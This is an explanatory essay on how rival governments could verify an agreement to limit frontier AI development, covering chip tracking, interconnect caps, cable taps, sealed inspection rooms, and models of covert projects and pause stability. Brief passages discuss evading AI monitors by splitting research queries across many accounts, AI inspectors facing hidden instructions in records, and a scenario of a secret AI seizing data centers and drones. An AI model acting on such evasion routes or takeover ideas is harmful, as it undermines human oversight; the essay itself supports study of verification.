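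A government's negotiating position is hard to interpret, because one that plans to cheat will resist inspections, but an honest one may also resist them if they could expose military secrets. Restraint at home is better evidence of a government's interest in an agreement. If it limits its own developers while its rival does nothing, it probably thinks the danger is worth reducing even if it acts alone. The limits would have to apply to development, though, since American restrictions on who may use a model do not show that the United States would stop building better ones.

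Roussel and colleagues cite public letters, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024 as signs that people see a greater risk. This evidence shows concern, but not how leaders weigh a disaster against winning. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Under the essay's formula, a 10% risk produces an assurance game only if a disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

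Shared safety research could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together, but it would not always make a deal easier. If it raised both estimates from 30% to 60%, neither government would want to cheat a partner it trusted. If it lowered them from 60% to 30%, the world might well be safer, but each government would gain more from cheating, so inspectors would have to catch more of it.

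## Can each side check what the other does?

To check that a rival is keeping to a limit on AI development, a government has to find out where the rival's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether the rival's account of that use is true and complete. A mistake on any of these can let a violation go unnoticed, even if the other checks are done well. For example, inspectors may watch every chip in one data center but miss a violation at another that is not on their list.

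*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely separate ways to get this information, called layers. Three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle expose a violation by itself, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could use the human layers with little preparation, but they expect that a cheating government could get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

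### Finding the chips

Governments could assign each new AI chip an ID at the factory and track it to a registered data center. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that governments could begin such visits immediately. The visits show a site's location and size, but not what its chips compute. They also do little about chips that smugglers or secretive owners acquired before the registry began.

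Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a question, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the response time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance in km = 200 × response time in ms ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers from it. A slow connection can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. The main risk is that someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device near the server. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

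It is unclear how small a site must be before inspectors can safely ignore it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reported in July 2026 that the largest successful training run across scattered computers had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models this way with little loss, so inspectors would have to monitor small data centers too. Their assumption is safer for a treaty meant to last, because a government that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to scatter its training, even though companies have little reason to do so today.

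### Seeing what the chips do

Many AI chips already have security features that can restrict them to approved code and produce a signed record of what they ran. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors a clearer view than any other method. But China would have to trust an American chip designer to provide honest reports on American data centers, and the United States would have to trust Huawei to do the same for Chinese ones.

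Checking the chips themselves is very hard. In the 2026 MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon. The change added no circuitry, and even an electron microscope would probably have missed it.

One alternative is to put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Cankaya now advises researchers to give very low priority to complex processors that both rival states could trust, and to build systems that don't need them.

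Inspectors could instead monitor the data that chips exchange. A large training run uses many copies of a model that must keep exchanging updates, while copies that serve customers can run independently. A device that capped the data passing between groups of chips would make training very slow but barely affect customers.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported a working prototype on four Nvidia chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions took around 10 kilobytes. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes, still under their proposed cap of 1 megabyte. They also tried to evade the cap with DiLoCo, in which machines train separately and share their results only occasionally. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts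 still far exceeded the cap.

The test shows that training a model and running it for customers look different on a small system, but it is weak evidence of whether inspectors could catch a government breaking an agreement. The monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so the owner could have falsified the software's reports. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also looks more like running a model for customers than the training in the test did.

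Training methods that send less data between groups of chips could also weaken the cap. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so one full update takes about 1.3 terabytes. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second on each group, sending it would take 37 hours, compared with perhaps ten seconds for an ordinary training step. If the groups shared updates only every 500 steps, they would work for 83 minutes and then wait 37 hours, making training about 28 times slower. If they also compressed each update a hundredfold, the wait would fall to 22 minutes and the cap would lengthen the run by only about a quarter. A treaty would give cheats a reason to develop such methods, but nobody has shown that frontier training works with updates this rare and compressed.

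Plan A would therefore remove the high-speed network between racks of chips, limit the slower one that remained, and regularly wipe each rack's memory so that a hidden training run could not build up progress. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a wipe took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Wiping racks without built-in drives might take less than an hour.

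Power meters and other sensors reveal less about a developer's secrets, but they are poor at identifying what a chip is doing. One tester got an AI model to train another while the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. A government could probably disguise training as other work in a similar way. Sensors are more useful for measuring the total amount of work the chips did.

### Checking the declared record

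An inspector can check a data center owner's account of its computing work by repeating some of that work. To make this possible, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that enters or leaves the data center. Each tap turns the passing data into hashes, short codes that change completely if anyone alters the data but don't reveal its contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.

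Inspectors can later choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The owner feeds that data into a sealed computer system at the site. The system checks that the data matches the hashes, repeats the computation, and reports whether the result was the same and complied with the rules. If the owner can't produce the data, or produces data that doesn't match, it fails the test. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to fool future tests too.

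Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round off numbers, and the result can change slightly with the order in which they add them. An honest owner might therefore fail the test. Cankaya argues that owners can avoid this by keeping a few extra records, such as how many requests a chip handled together, and has demonstrated exact replay with a small Chinese model. An engineer who commented on the proposal warned that every part of the software would have to behave identically, and that any update could break the replay. But DeepSeek and another developer, Thinking Machines, already use repeatable methods to train models, and Thinking Machines puts the loss of speed at about 5%. That slowdown looks bearable for a company that designs its software this way, though no one has tried to require these methods of a whole industry.

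Some rules also require judgment. A computer can easily confirm that a model is on an approved list, but it is harder to decide whether the model's answers helped someone design a weapon. Cankaya would have AI inspectors make these judgments, and the inspectors would need protection from instructions hidden in the records they read.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal violations that sensors miss, including work at an undeclared site. Whistleblower programs would give staff a safe way to report cheating, and perhaps a reward for doing so. Interviewers could question staff separately and compare their answers. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit sources and study satellite images without the other government's permission.

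If each of n people who know about a violation has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knew a secret had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the secret would come out 87% of the time with 200 people and 18% of the time with 20. In practice their choices are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families, which could reduce everyone's chance of reporting at once. For such reasons, Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well any of the three human layers would work, while Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to work. Better lie detectors would help interviewers, but a government could also use them to find dissidents.

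*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. A country can use satellites and spies without the other side's help, but it needs permission to make visits and an agreement about chips to use special hardware. The methods that are easiest to start using reveal the least about what happens inside a computer.

### One training run from start to finish

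Suppose a Chinese company tells American inspectors that it will train a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run needs about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take about 30 days on 2,000 H100-equivalents working at 40% of their top speed. The data center has 3,000 such chips, and the other 1,000 serve customers.

Before the run, inspectors compare the chips with the registry and check every cable that leaves the building. The company gives them hashes of its code and training data, so it cannot later claim to have used something else. During the run, taps around the whole cluster record what enters and leaves. The company also provides a hash of the model after every training step, which comes to about 260,000 hashes at ten seconds a step.

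The inspectors then choose 300 steps at random. For each one, the company supplies the model as it was before the step, along with the data it used, and a trusted computer repeats the step. If the company lied about 1% of the steps, the chance of catching at least one lie is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The 300 steps together took only 50 minutes of the original run. But if the company lied about 0.1% of the steps, the chance of catching it falls to 26%. Repeating random steps therefore exposes large lies with little computation but can easily miss small ones. One copy of the model in training takes up about a terabyte, so to limit storage the company would probably save a copy every hour and reconstruct the steps in between when inspectors asked for them.

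A true record can still be incomplete, so the inspectors check whether it accounts for all the chips' time. In 30 days, 3,000 chips provide 90,000 chip-days. The training run accounts for 60,000 of them. If customer records explain another 26,000, the remaining 4,000 would be enough for a secret run of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 14 times the size MIRI's draft treaty would allow without permission. Power meters could help show whether the chips were idle during that time.

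The company could also understate its efficiency. If the chips actually ran at 50% of their top speed, the training would finish in about 24 days, leaving enough time for a secret run a quarter as large as the declared one. Inspectors would therefore need to know how fast an honest run should go, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Timing the repeated steps would not fully settle this, because a small trusted computer can't reproduce the speed of 2,000 chips working together. Interviewers could ask each engineer separately how long the run took.

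Finally, the inspectors test the finished model and use its hash to check that the company releases the same one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety tests and a model's later uses among the things governments may want to verify. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still young, so inspectors could misjudge a model even if they were certain which one they had.

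### How soon could governments use these methods?

Estimates differ partly because researchers have different agreements in mind, and partly because they expect different amounts of access.

| Source | What is possible early on | What needs more work | What the inspected country must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Visits to count and watch chips | Most technical methods, which need years of research | More physical access where technology is missing |
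| Baker and colleagues | Some evidence from staff and spies | Chip features, taps and sensors, with no firm date | Several overlapping systems |
| Harack and colleagues | Pooled projects and some sharing of knowledge or chips | Rules on data center computing, within about five years of serious effort | Special devices and a jointly checked data center |
| Plan A | Chip tracking | Monitoring equipment, in one to two years | Publication of nearly all frontier research |
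| Cankaya | Taps made mostly from existing parts | A complete system, which no one has built or attacked in a realistic test | Guards, sealed rooms and random checks |

Sources disagree most sharply about whether governments could start checking each other now. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked beside company staff, questioned them and examined records could make a large unapproved training run as hard to hide as an airplane taking off. David (in Somerville) considers the technical tools unready in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, an online review published on December 1, 2026. David expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

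The difficulty of verification depends on what an agreement still permits, which helps reconcile these views. Inspectors need no new technology to confirm that a known data center is switched off. It would be much harder to confirm that a data center serving a billion customers was not also training a model. *Article VII* of the draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It* makes a related comparison with nuclear safeguards, which let countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes because inspectors monitor it. Without good monitoring of chips, a strict limit on training would mean giving up much of the useful work that chips do.

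The equipment may not be expensive. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the site's cost, or under $2 million for a $20 billion site. Taps between the chips inside would be much harder to install because they would have to handle far more data. Cankaya's target for a complete system is less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, or under $200 million for the same site. Guards, inspectors and delays would add to the cost.

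Progress also depends on "a small group of engineers" (Perrigo, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, August 2026). Governments could probably shorten the wait by paying for more engineers, but some steps, such as attacking a finished system to find its weaknesses, cannot start until the system is built.

### What inspectors would still miss

Research on algorithms leaves little trace, so most of these methods would miss it. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, a limit they chose partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. If a treaty also restricted research, inspectors would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Plan A proposes publishing research from declared sites, which would reduce the problem but would not reveal work done elsewhere.

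Inspectors also have to decide what an odd result means. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. At one million a day, if one in a million legitimate workloads failed the check because of a faulty chip or a software error, the system would produce about 365 false alarms a year. A government that treated every one as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but if it learned to ignore them, the other side could pass off a real violation as another malfunction.

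Cankaya therefore wants both countries to test the system first, learn what its normal errors look like, and agree on how an investigation would proceed. The owner would have to reveal more at each stage until investigators could tell a fault from a violation. But Cankaya leaves the details of this investigation to others. Those details matter a great deal because investigators can misread ambiguous evidence, as American officials did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they were overconfident that it had weapons of mass destruction.

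Officials can also err in the other direction. One critic of Plan A observes that in the plan's own accounts of how it might fail, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the warnings away. A president who had staked a career on the deal, or whose economy depended on the other country's data centers, might prefer to believe that a mismatch was an accident, and more sensors would not solve that problem.

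### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections often fail because they must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that they help a rival win a war. For some weapons, no amount of inspection does both. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union.

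AI chips are awkward to inspect because armies and intelligence agencies use the same ones as companies. An inspector who checked that a military data center was not training a forbidden model might also learn which targets its analysts were studying. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

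Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem. They built devices that measured a warhead's radiation inside a closed system and showed inspectors only whether the warhead passed, because the measurements could reveal its design. After three decades, however, they had not managed to build complex electronics that both sides could trust.

Cankaya's design is meant to work without such electronics. The sealed room would contain at least three computers: one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each would repeat the same computation, and no result would leave the room unless their results matched. The owner would receive a copy of every message sent to the inspectors and could confirm that it contained only what both governments had allowed. Simple glass splitters would make the copies. Both sides could examine the splitters under a microscope, because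 they contain no electronics that could hide a program.

Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked data center, perhaps in a neutral country, to run sensitive computations for both sides. This would leave fewer places to guard, but secret data would have to be sent to it. Cankaya prefers a sealed room inside each data center, so that the data would never leave, even in encrypted form. That requires many more rooms, and a leak from any of them could be serious.

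How serious a leak would be depends on what is being kept secret. If someone could smuggle out 1,000 bits a second through faint radio signals or small changes in power use, stealing a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 250 years. Stealing a one-page description of a better training method would take less than a minute. These designs can therefore protect a model's weights much more easily than the ideas behind it. Plan A avoids some of this difficulty by making companies publish their ideas, but no army would agree to publish its plans.

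A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving that a computation was correct without revealing the data, could remove the need for sealed rooms. Such proofs are still very slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, researchers needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving only a random sample of computations could make the method practical. If a proof took a million times as much work as the original computation, a data center that set aside 0.1% of its capacity could prove one computation in a billion. That might expose a large secret training run but would miss many smaller violations.

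None of these methods can hide a data center's location from inspectors, and visits may also show how it gets its power and cooling. This information would help a rival plan an attack. Inspections give away little about a large commercial site, which satellites can already see, but they may give away a great deal about a secret military one. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from sensitive sites where possible. Governments could then open most of their data centers to inspectors and have fewer exceptions to argue about.

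### A test both countries could watch

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the blast. The two governments had argued for years about whether they could verify compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The treaty took effect in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this joint experiment as one that helped advance arms control.

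A similar exercise could show whether AI verification works. The two countries could equip a real data center with several thousand chips and use it for a few months to run declared training and serve ordinary customers. One team would try to train a model in secret while another tried to steal information that the organizers had planted. Experts from both countries would record how many secret runs the verification system caught, how many false alarms it raised, how much it slowed normal work, and how much information leaked.

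If the system regularly caught secret runs that used 1% of the chips, cost no more than 1% of the hardware and leaked almost nothing, Plan A's estimate of one to two years would look credible. If the attackers won easily, governments that wanted strict limits would have to close many data centers or give inspectors far more access. Even after a good result, the test would need repeating as methods improved, because a government could copy the equipment and practice attacking it in private.

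The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed that the United States build a fully verifiable data center, provide shared test equipment and offer prizes for solving the remaining problems. The commitments that Washington and Beijing made in September 2026 do not include a joint test, but in November, Chinese, American and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what the two countries could verify and what they could learn from past cooperation.

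## Could a hidden project overtake the declared ones?

Inspectors will probably miss some chips, so an agreement has to survive whatever a government could do with them before anyone found out. The AI Futures Project has modeled this for Plan A, in work that Timewell says Brendan Halstead led. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports about a 10% chance that a covert project would match top human experts, undetected, before 2040. That estimate depends more on whether the project could steal or copy what the declared projects had built than on how many chips a government could hide.

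### How many chips could a government keep back?

The AI Futures Project considered a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that, if both governments act competently, China could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States clear proof of cheating. A reader quoted this estimate, along with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a July 2026 comment on Larsen's list of research topics. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the hidden project has about 500,000, or 0.25%. The supplements were still changing as late as September 23, so the July estimates may be out of date.

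In the year before a deal, inspectors are not yet in the factories, so a government could hold back part of its own factories' output or buy foreign chips through other companies and countries. Chinese buyers already buy chips this way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and more than the branch requires. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) reports that China's spy agency is running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get advanced chips.

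Smuggling chips past American customs is easier than hiding them from inspectors inside China. Companies presumably run most smuggled chips in ordinary data centers, where inspectors could count them. Chips bought by 2025 will also be old by 2029.

The cost also rules out small smugglers as the main suppliers of a hidden government project. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4 million. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 430 H100s, while 500,000 would cost around $16 billion. C4ADS also describes a much larger buyer, the Southeast Asian importer Megaspeed, which bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in four years and whose owners may have ties to China. The case shows how hard it can be to tell who controls a very large purchase, though unclear ownership doesn't prove that chips were diverted.

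### How much slower is a smaller project?

In the branch with 500,000 hidden chips, the covert project matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The deal takes full effect in 2030, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence, and one baffled reader asked why that last year of work would take the hidden project more than ten years. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress and the hidden project has very little of it.

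If an intelligence explosion slows sixfold with every tenfold cut in compute, as Larsen's ratio implies, a project with R times less compute is slower by a factor of:

6^(log₁₀ R)

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The formula then gives a 14-fold slowdown, so a year's work that began in 2030 would end in 2044, the same date as in the branch. If the thirtyfold gap refers to a project with 500,000 chips, a leading company had about 15 million. The table shows how long one year of that company's work would take with other numbers of hidden chips, with columns for Larsen's best guess and the two ends of his 80% interval.

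| Hidden H100-equivalents | If ten times less compute is 3.5 times slower | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 11 years | 29 years | 49 years |
| 500,000 | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 1.5 million | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 2.8 million | 2.5 years | 4 years | 5 years |

With the July median of 1.5 million chips, the hidden project would finish in 2036, four years before the declared ones. The number of hidden chips matters a great deal, although the AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed than this formula, and its 10% figure also accounts for the chance of being caught.

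The ratio may not hold over such a large gap. Some methods show their value only in large experiments, which a small project can't run. One participant in the online discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a hidden project would fall further behind than the formula implies. Its chips would also wear out. If half failed every five years and the project could not replace them, 500,000 chips would fall to 125,000 by 2040.

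A government could also assign hundreds of good researchers to a hidden project, and having fewer chips wouldn't slow their thinking. Even 500,000 chips, working together at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, could complete a training run of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 45 times the size of Llama 3.1's. The run would be somewhat smaller if the government scattered the chips to avoid notice.

### Would anyone notice in time?

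A slow project gives spies and whistleblowers more time to find it. One participant put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. If that means 70% over ten years, with the same risk every year, the chance of discovery is about 11% a year. A project that needed 14 years would then have about an 18% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 49% for one that needed six years. Limiting the number of hidden chips therefore slows a project and makes it more likely to be discovered before it finishes.

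The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 both governments will be very confident that no covert project exists, because of lie detectors and AI systems that can inspect private records without revealing them. One of its authors put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds if AI stops at the level of top human experts. It thinks inspectors without these tools would still very likely find a covert project with 500,000 chips, but it is less sure. It gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens before 2040, and considers a covert project's success much less likely.

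### Stealing or copying the declared models

In the branch, the hidden project spends about 13 of its 14 years reaching the level of top human experts. Under Plan A, Anthropic, Alibaba and others have AI that good by 2035. If the hidden project stole the weights of one of those models, it could skip most of the work. The last step, from that level to superintelligence, takes about a year in the branch. It might take longer in 2035 because the project would have had less time to improve its own methods, but superintelligence could still arrive well before 2044, and perhaps before 2040.

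Copies of the stolen model would also work as researchers. One reader assumed that running a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 performs at full speed. If an expert-level AI needed the same, 500,000 such chips running at 40% of their top speed could run 200,000 copies. The real requirement could be many times higher or lower, but even 20,000 copies would be several times the technical staff of today's leading companies.

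The 10% estimate therefore depends on how secure the weights are. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that security researchers have warned the White House that Chinese spies could penetrate all the new American AI data centers. Plan A would limit how fast data can leave a site, but this would not affect a spy who had already taken the weights. Larsen answers that development would stay paused until both governments were confident of preventing theft. The January 2030 restart could slip without harming the plan, but the plan depends to some extent on the two sides eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. If they never agreed, the pause would have to continue, turning Plan A into a halt.

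Copying a model by training another on its answers, known as distillation, is easier than stealing it but gains less. The newsletter ExoBrain reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Under Plan A anyone could use the best models, so a covert project could collect answers through ordinary customers. A copy could bring the project near the ceiling set for declared companies, but the project would need its own research to exceed it.

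The AI Futures Project assumes that monitors would notice if a covert project used public models to do AI research. They would probably notice if someone asked outright for a better training method. They would have more trouble noticing a project that broke its research into ordinary questions about mathematics or programming and sent them from thousands of accounts. Larsen lists better limits on what a project can gain from distillation as a topic for further work.

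### Published research

Plan A would also publish most of the declared projects' methods, so the hidden project could use them. Suppose a leading company could have built expert-level AI with the chips it had when the deal began. A project with 30 times less compute could do the same once methods became 30 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, that takes:

years = ln(30) ÷ ln(a)

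If the improvement is threefold a year, as MIRI's researchers assume, the hidden project needs just over three years. If regulators cut the improvement to 1.5 times a year, it needs more than eight. To hold the project off for ten years, regulators would have to keep the improvement it could use below about 1.4 times a year.

Plan A restrains new algorithms because a covert project can learn a new method by reading about it, but can't get ten million chips that way. One critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making conversation smoother. The technique also makes its model slightly smarter, and American and European companies copy it before any regulator has decided whether to object. If regulators could only halve the pace, so that the threefold gain took two years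 instead of one, the covert project would catch up in about six years, in 2036.

Public research was also supposed to slow on its own, because a company gains less from a discovery it cannot keep to itself. Romeo Dean, who led the plan's verification research, has conceded that most of the slowdown must come from regulation, according to a podcast host who took part in the discussion. Another participant worried about models whose weights are already public, since anyone could use newly published techniques to make them more dangerous.

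### A far more efficient algorithm

All of these estimates assume that advanced AI needs a huge number of chips, but the human brain is evidence that it might not. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, about 250 H100s could simulate one at 100 times its normal speed, so that it lived through 25 years in three months. A project with 500,000 chips could run 2,000 of these simulations at once. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but having 30 times as much compute would give little protection against someone who did.

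An author answered that this risk is another reason to get progress from compute instead of algorithms. The reader who had raised the problem asked what would stop a secret project from discovering the forbidden algorithms itself, and got no answer in that exchange. Plan A would make such a discovery less likely because the project would have less published work to build on, but neither Plan A nor a halt could rule it out.

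### Why hidden chips matter more under a halt

Under Plan A the declared projects keep growing, and on Davidson's growth figures a hidden stock of 500,000 chips would fall from one part in 400 of the world's compute to about one in four million by 2040. Under a halt, its share would stay at one in 400. If governments destroyed 99% of the declared chips but missed the hidden ones, the hidden project would own a fifth of what remained.

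Under a halt, a hidden project would also not have to catch up with declared projects that keep advancing. One Plan A author described a scenario set in 2040, in which AI development is halted and talks on restarting it have dragged on for years. A covert project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times better and is a few years from automating AI research. By the formula above, 100,000 chips would need 49 years to do one year of a leading company's work, or about 15 years at the fast end of Larsen's interval. This is too slow to threaten a ten-year agreement but could threaten one meant to last for decades, if the project could keep replacing its chips.

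A halt has protections that Plan A lacks. A hidden project would have no better model to steal or copy and, under MIRI's draft, little new research to read. Another participant expected the hidden stock of chips to shrink over time, as new officials leaked the secret or owners sold their chips to a buy-back program. The participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry thought Plan A was the more vulnerable of the two, because a secret AI that outsmarted everyone could seize part of the enormous declared data centers and take over the robots and drones already in use, instead of building its own.

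This participant also doubted that the United States or China would start a covert project if both were frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories. Someone replied that fear would only make them agree on a lower limit, and that each would still gain power by secretly exceeding it. If each is right in some circumstances, a covert project is more likely when a government signed under pressure than when all the governments sincerely want the halt.

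### What would narrow the range?

Larsen says most of the uncertainty about compute comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. AI companies could measure that from their own records. They could also give similar research teams a tenth, a thirtieth and a hundredth of the usual compute and see whether each cut slowed them as much as the formula predicts. That experiment would show whether small projects stall for lack of large experiments, which Plan A relies on.

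Other tests could start before any deal. A company could let one team try to steal a model's weights and another try to copy the model from its answers, while monitors tried to detect them. Data centers already have records of how quickly their chips fail, which would show how long a hidden stock of chips could last.

A better count of existing chips may be worth as much as any of this. In the table, the result ranges from 4 to 29 years depending on how many chips China could hide, and from 6 to 22 years depending on Larsen's ratio. Epoch AI's estimate of past smuggling also spans a more than fivefold range. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by matching manufacturers' sales records to chips that someone has seen running, and the United States could begin with its own companies' customers without waiting for China to agree.

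## How long could an agreement last?

Even if no hidden project succeeds, a pause may become harder to keep. Chips accumulate while AI development stands still, so a country that quit the pause in the third year could advance faster than one that quit in the first. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of this problem in November 2026. In its main example, two governments that gain from signing a pause would no longer find it worth keeping after about 19 months.

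### Why a six-month lead can last a year

In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader. The real gap is similar. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

The follower gains ground through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. It helps most when the follower has a lot to copy, and it fades as the gap closes. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower catches up after:

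T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose u is 3.9, so that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first, and δ is 13.2%. The formula gives 12 months. The follower starts by closing a sixth of the original gap each month, which would bring it level in six months if it kept up that speed. But it slows down as the gap shrinks because there is less to copy, so almost a third of the gap remains after six months. By the end, the follower has only its own research and moves at a fifth of its original speed.

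Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lead from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they imply. Diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. Kokotajlo also thinks Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, but nobody has measured how much.

In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. The initial catch-up time is still 12 months, so the leader could pause alone for about a year before the follower passed it. For a longer pause, the leader needs the follower to pause too.

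### What each side gains by agreeing, and by cheating

In Gan's agreement game, survival is worth 1 to each government and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, each can expect half of that control. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What a government does | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
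| Pauses, and so does its rival | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out, and its rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A pause between rivals is a prisoner's dilemma, so it needs monitoring. The government that keeps its word has a response window, the time in which it can detect cheating and respond before losing its position. If the follower cheats, the leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own program.

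Gan treats detection as a matter of chance. If monitoring would produce an average of m findings a month while someone cheats, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). A government that finds out in time restarts, because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). The cheat then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is not worth trying if:

3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5

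This holds when m × w is at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, which corresponds to a 32% chance of detection. With a 12-month window, monitoring has to produce at least 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

Monitoring costs each government 27 × m. The agreement is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5, which buys at most 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing the required 0.383 by this gives the shortest window the agreement can survive:

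w = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

If the window is any shorter, deterring a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

### How growing compute shortens the window

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a follower that breaks out a year later starts with the same AI but does its own research twice as fast. The table shows how this reduces the value of the deal, with racing worth 1.0 throughout.

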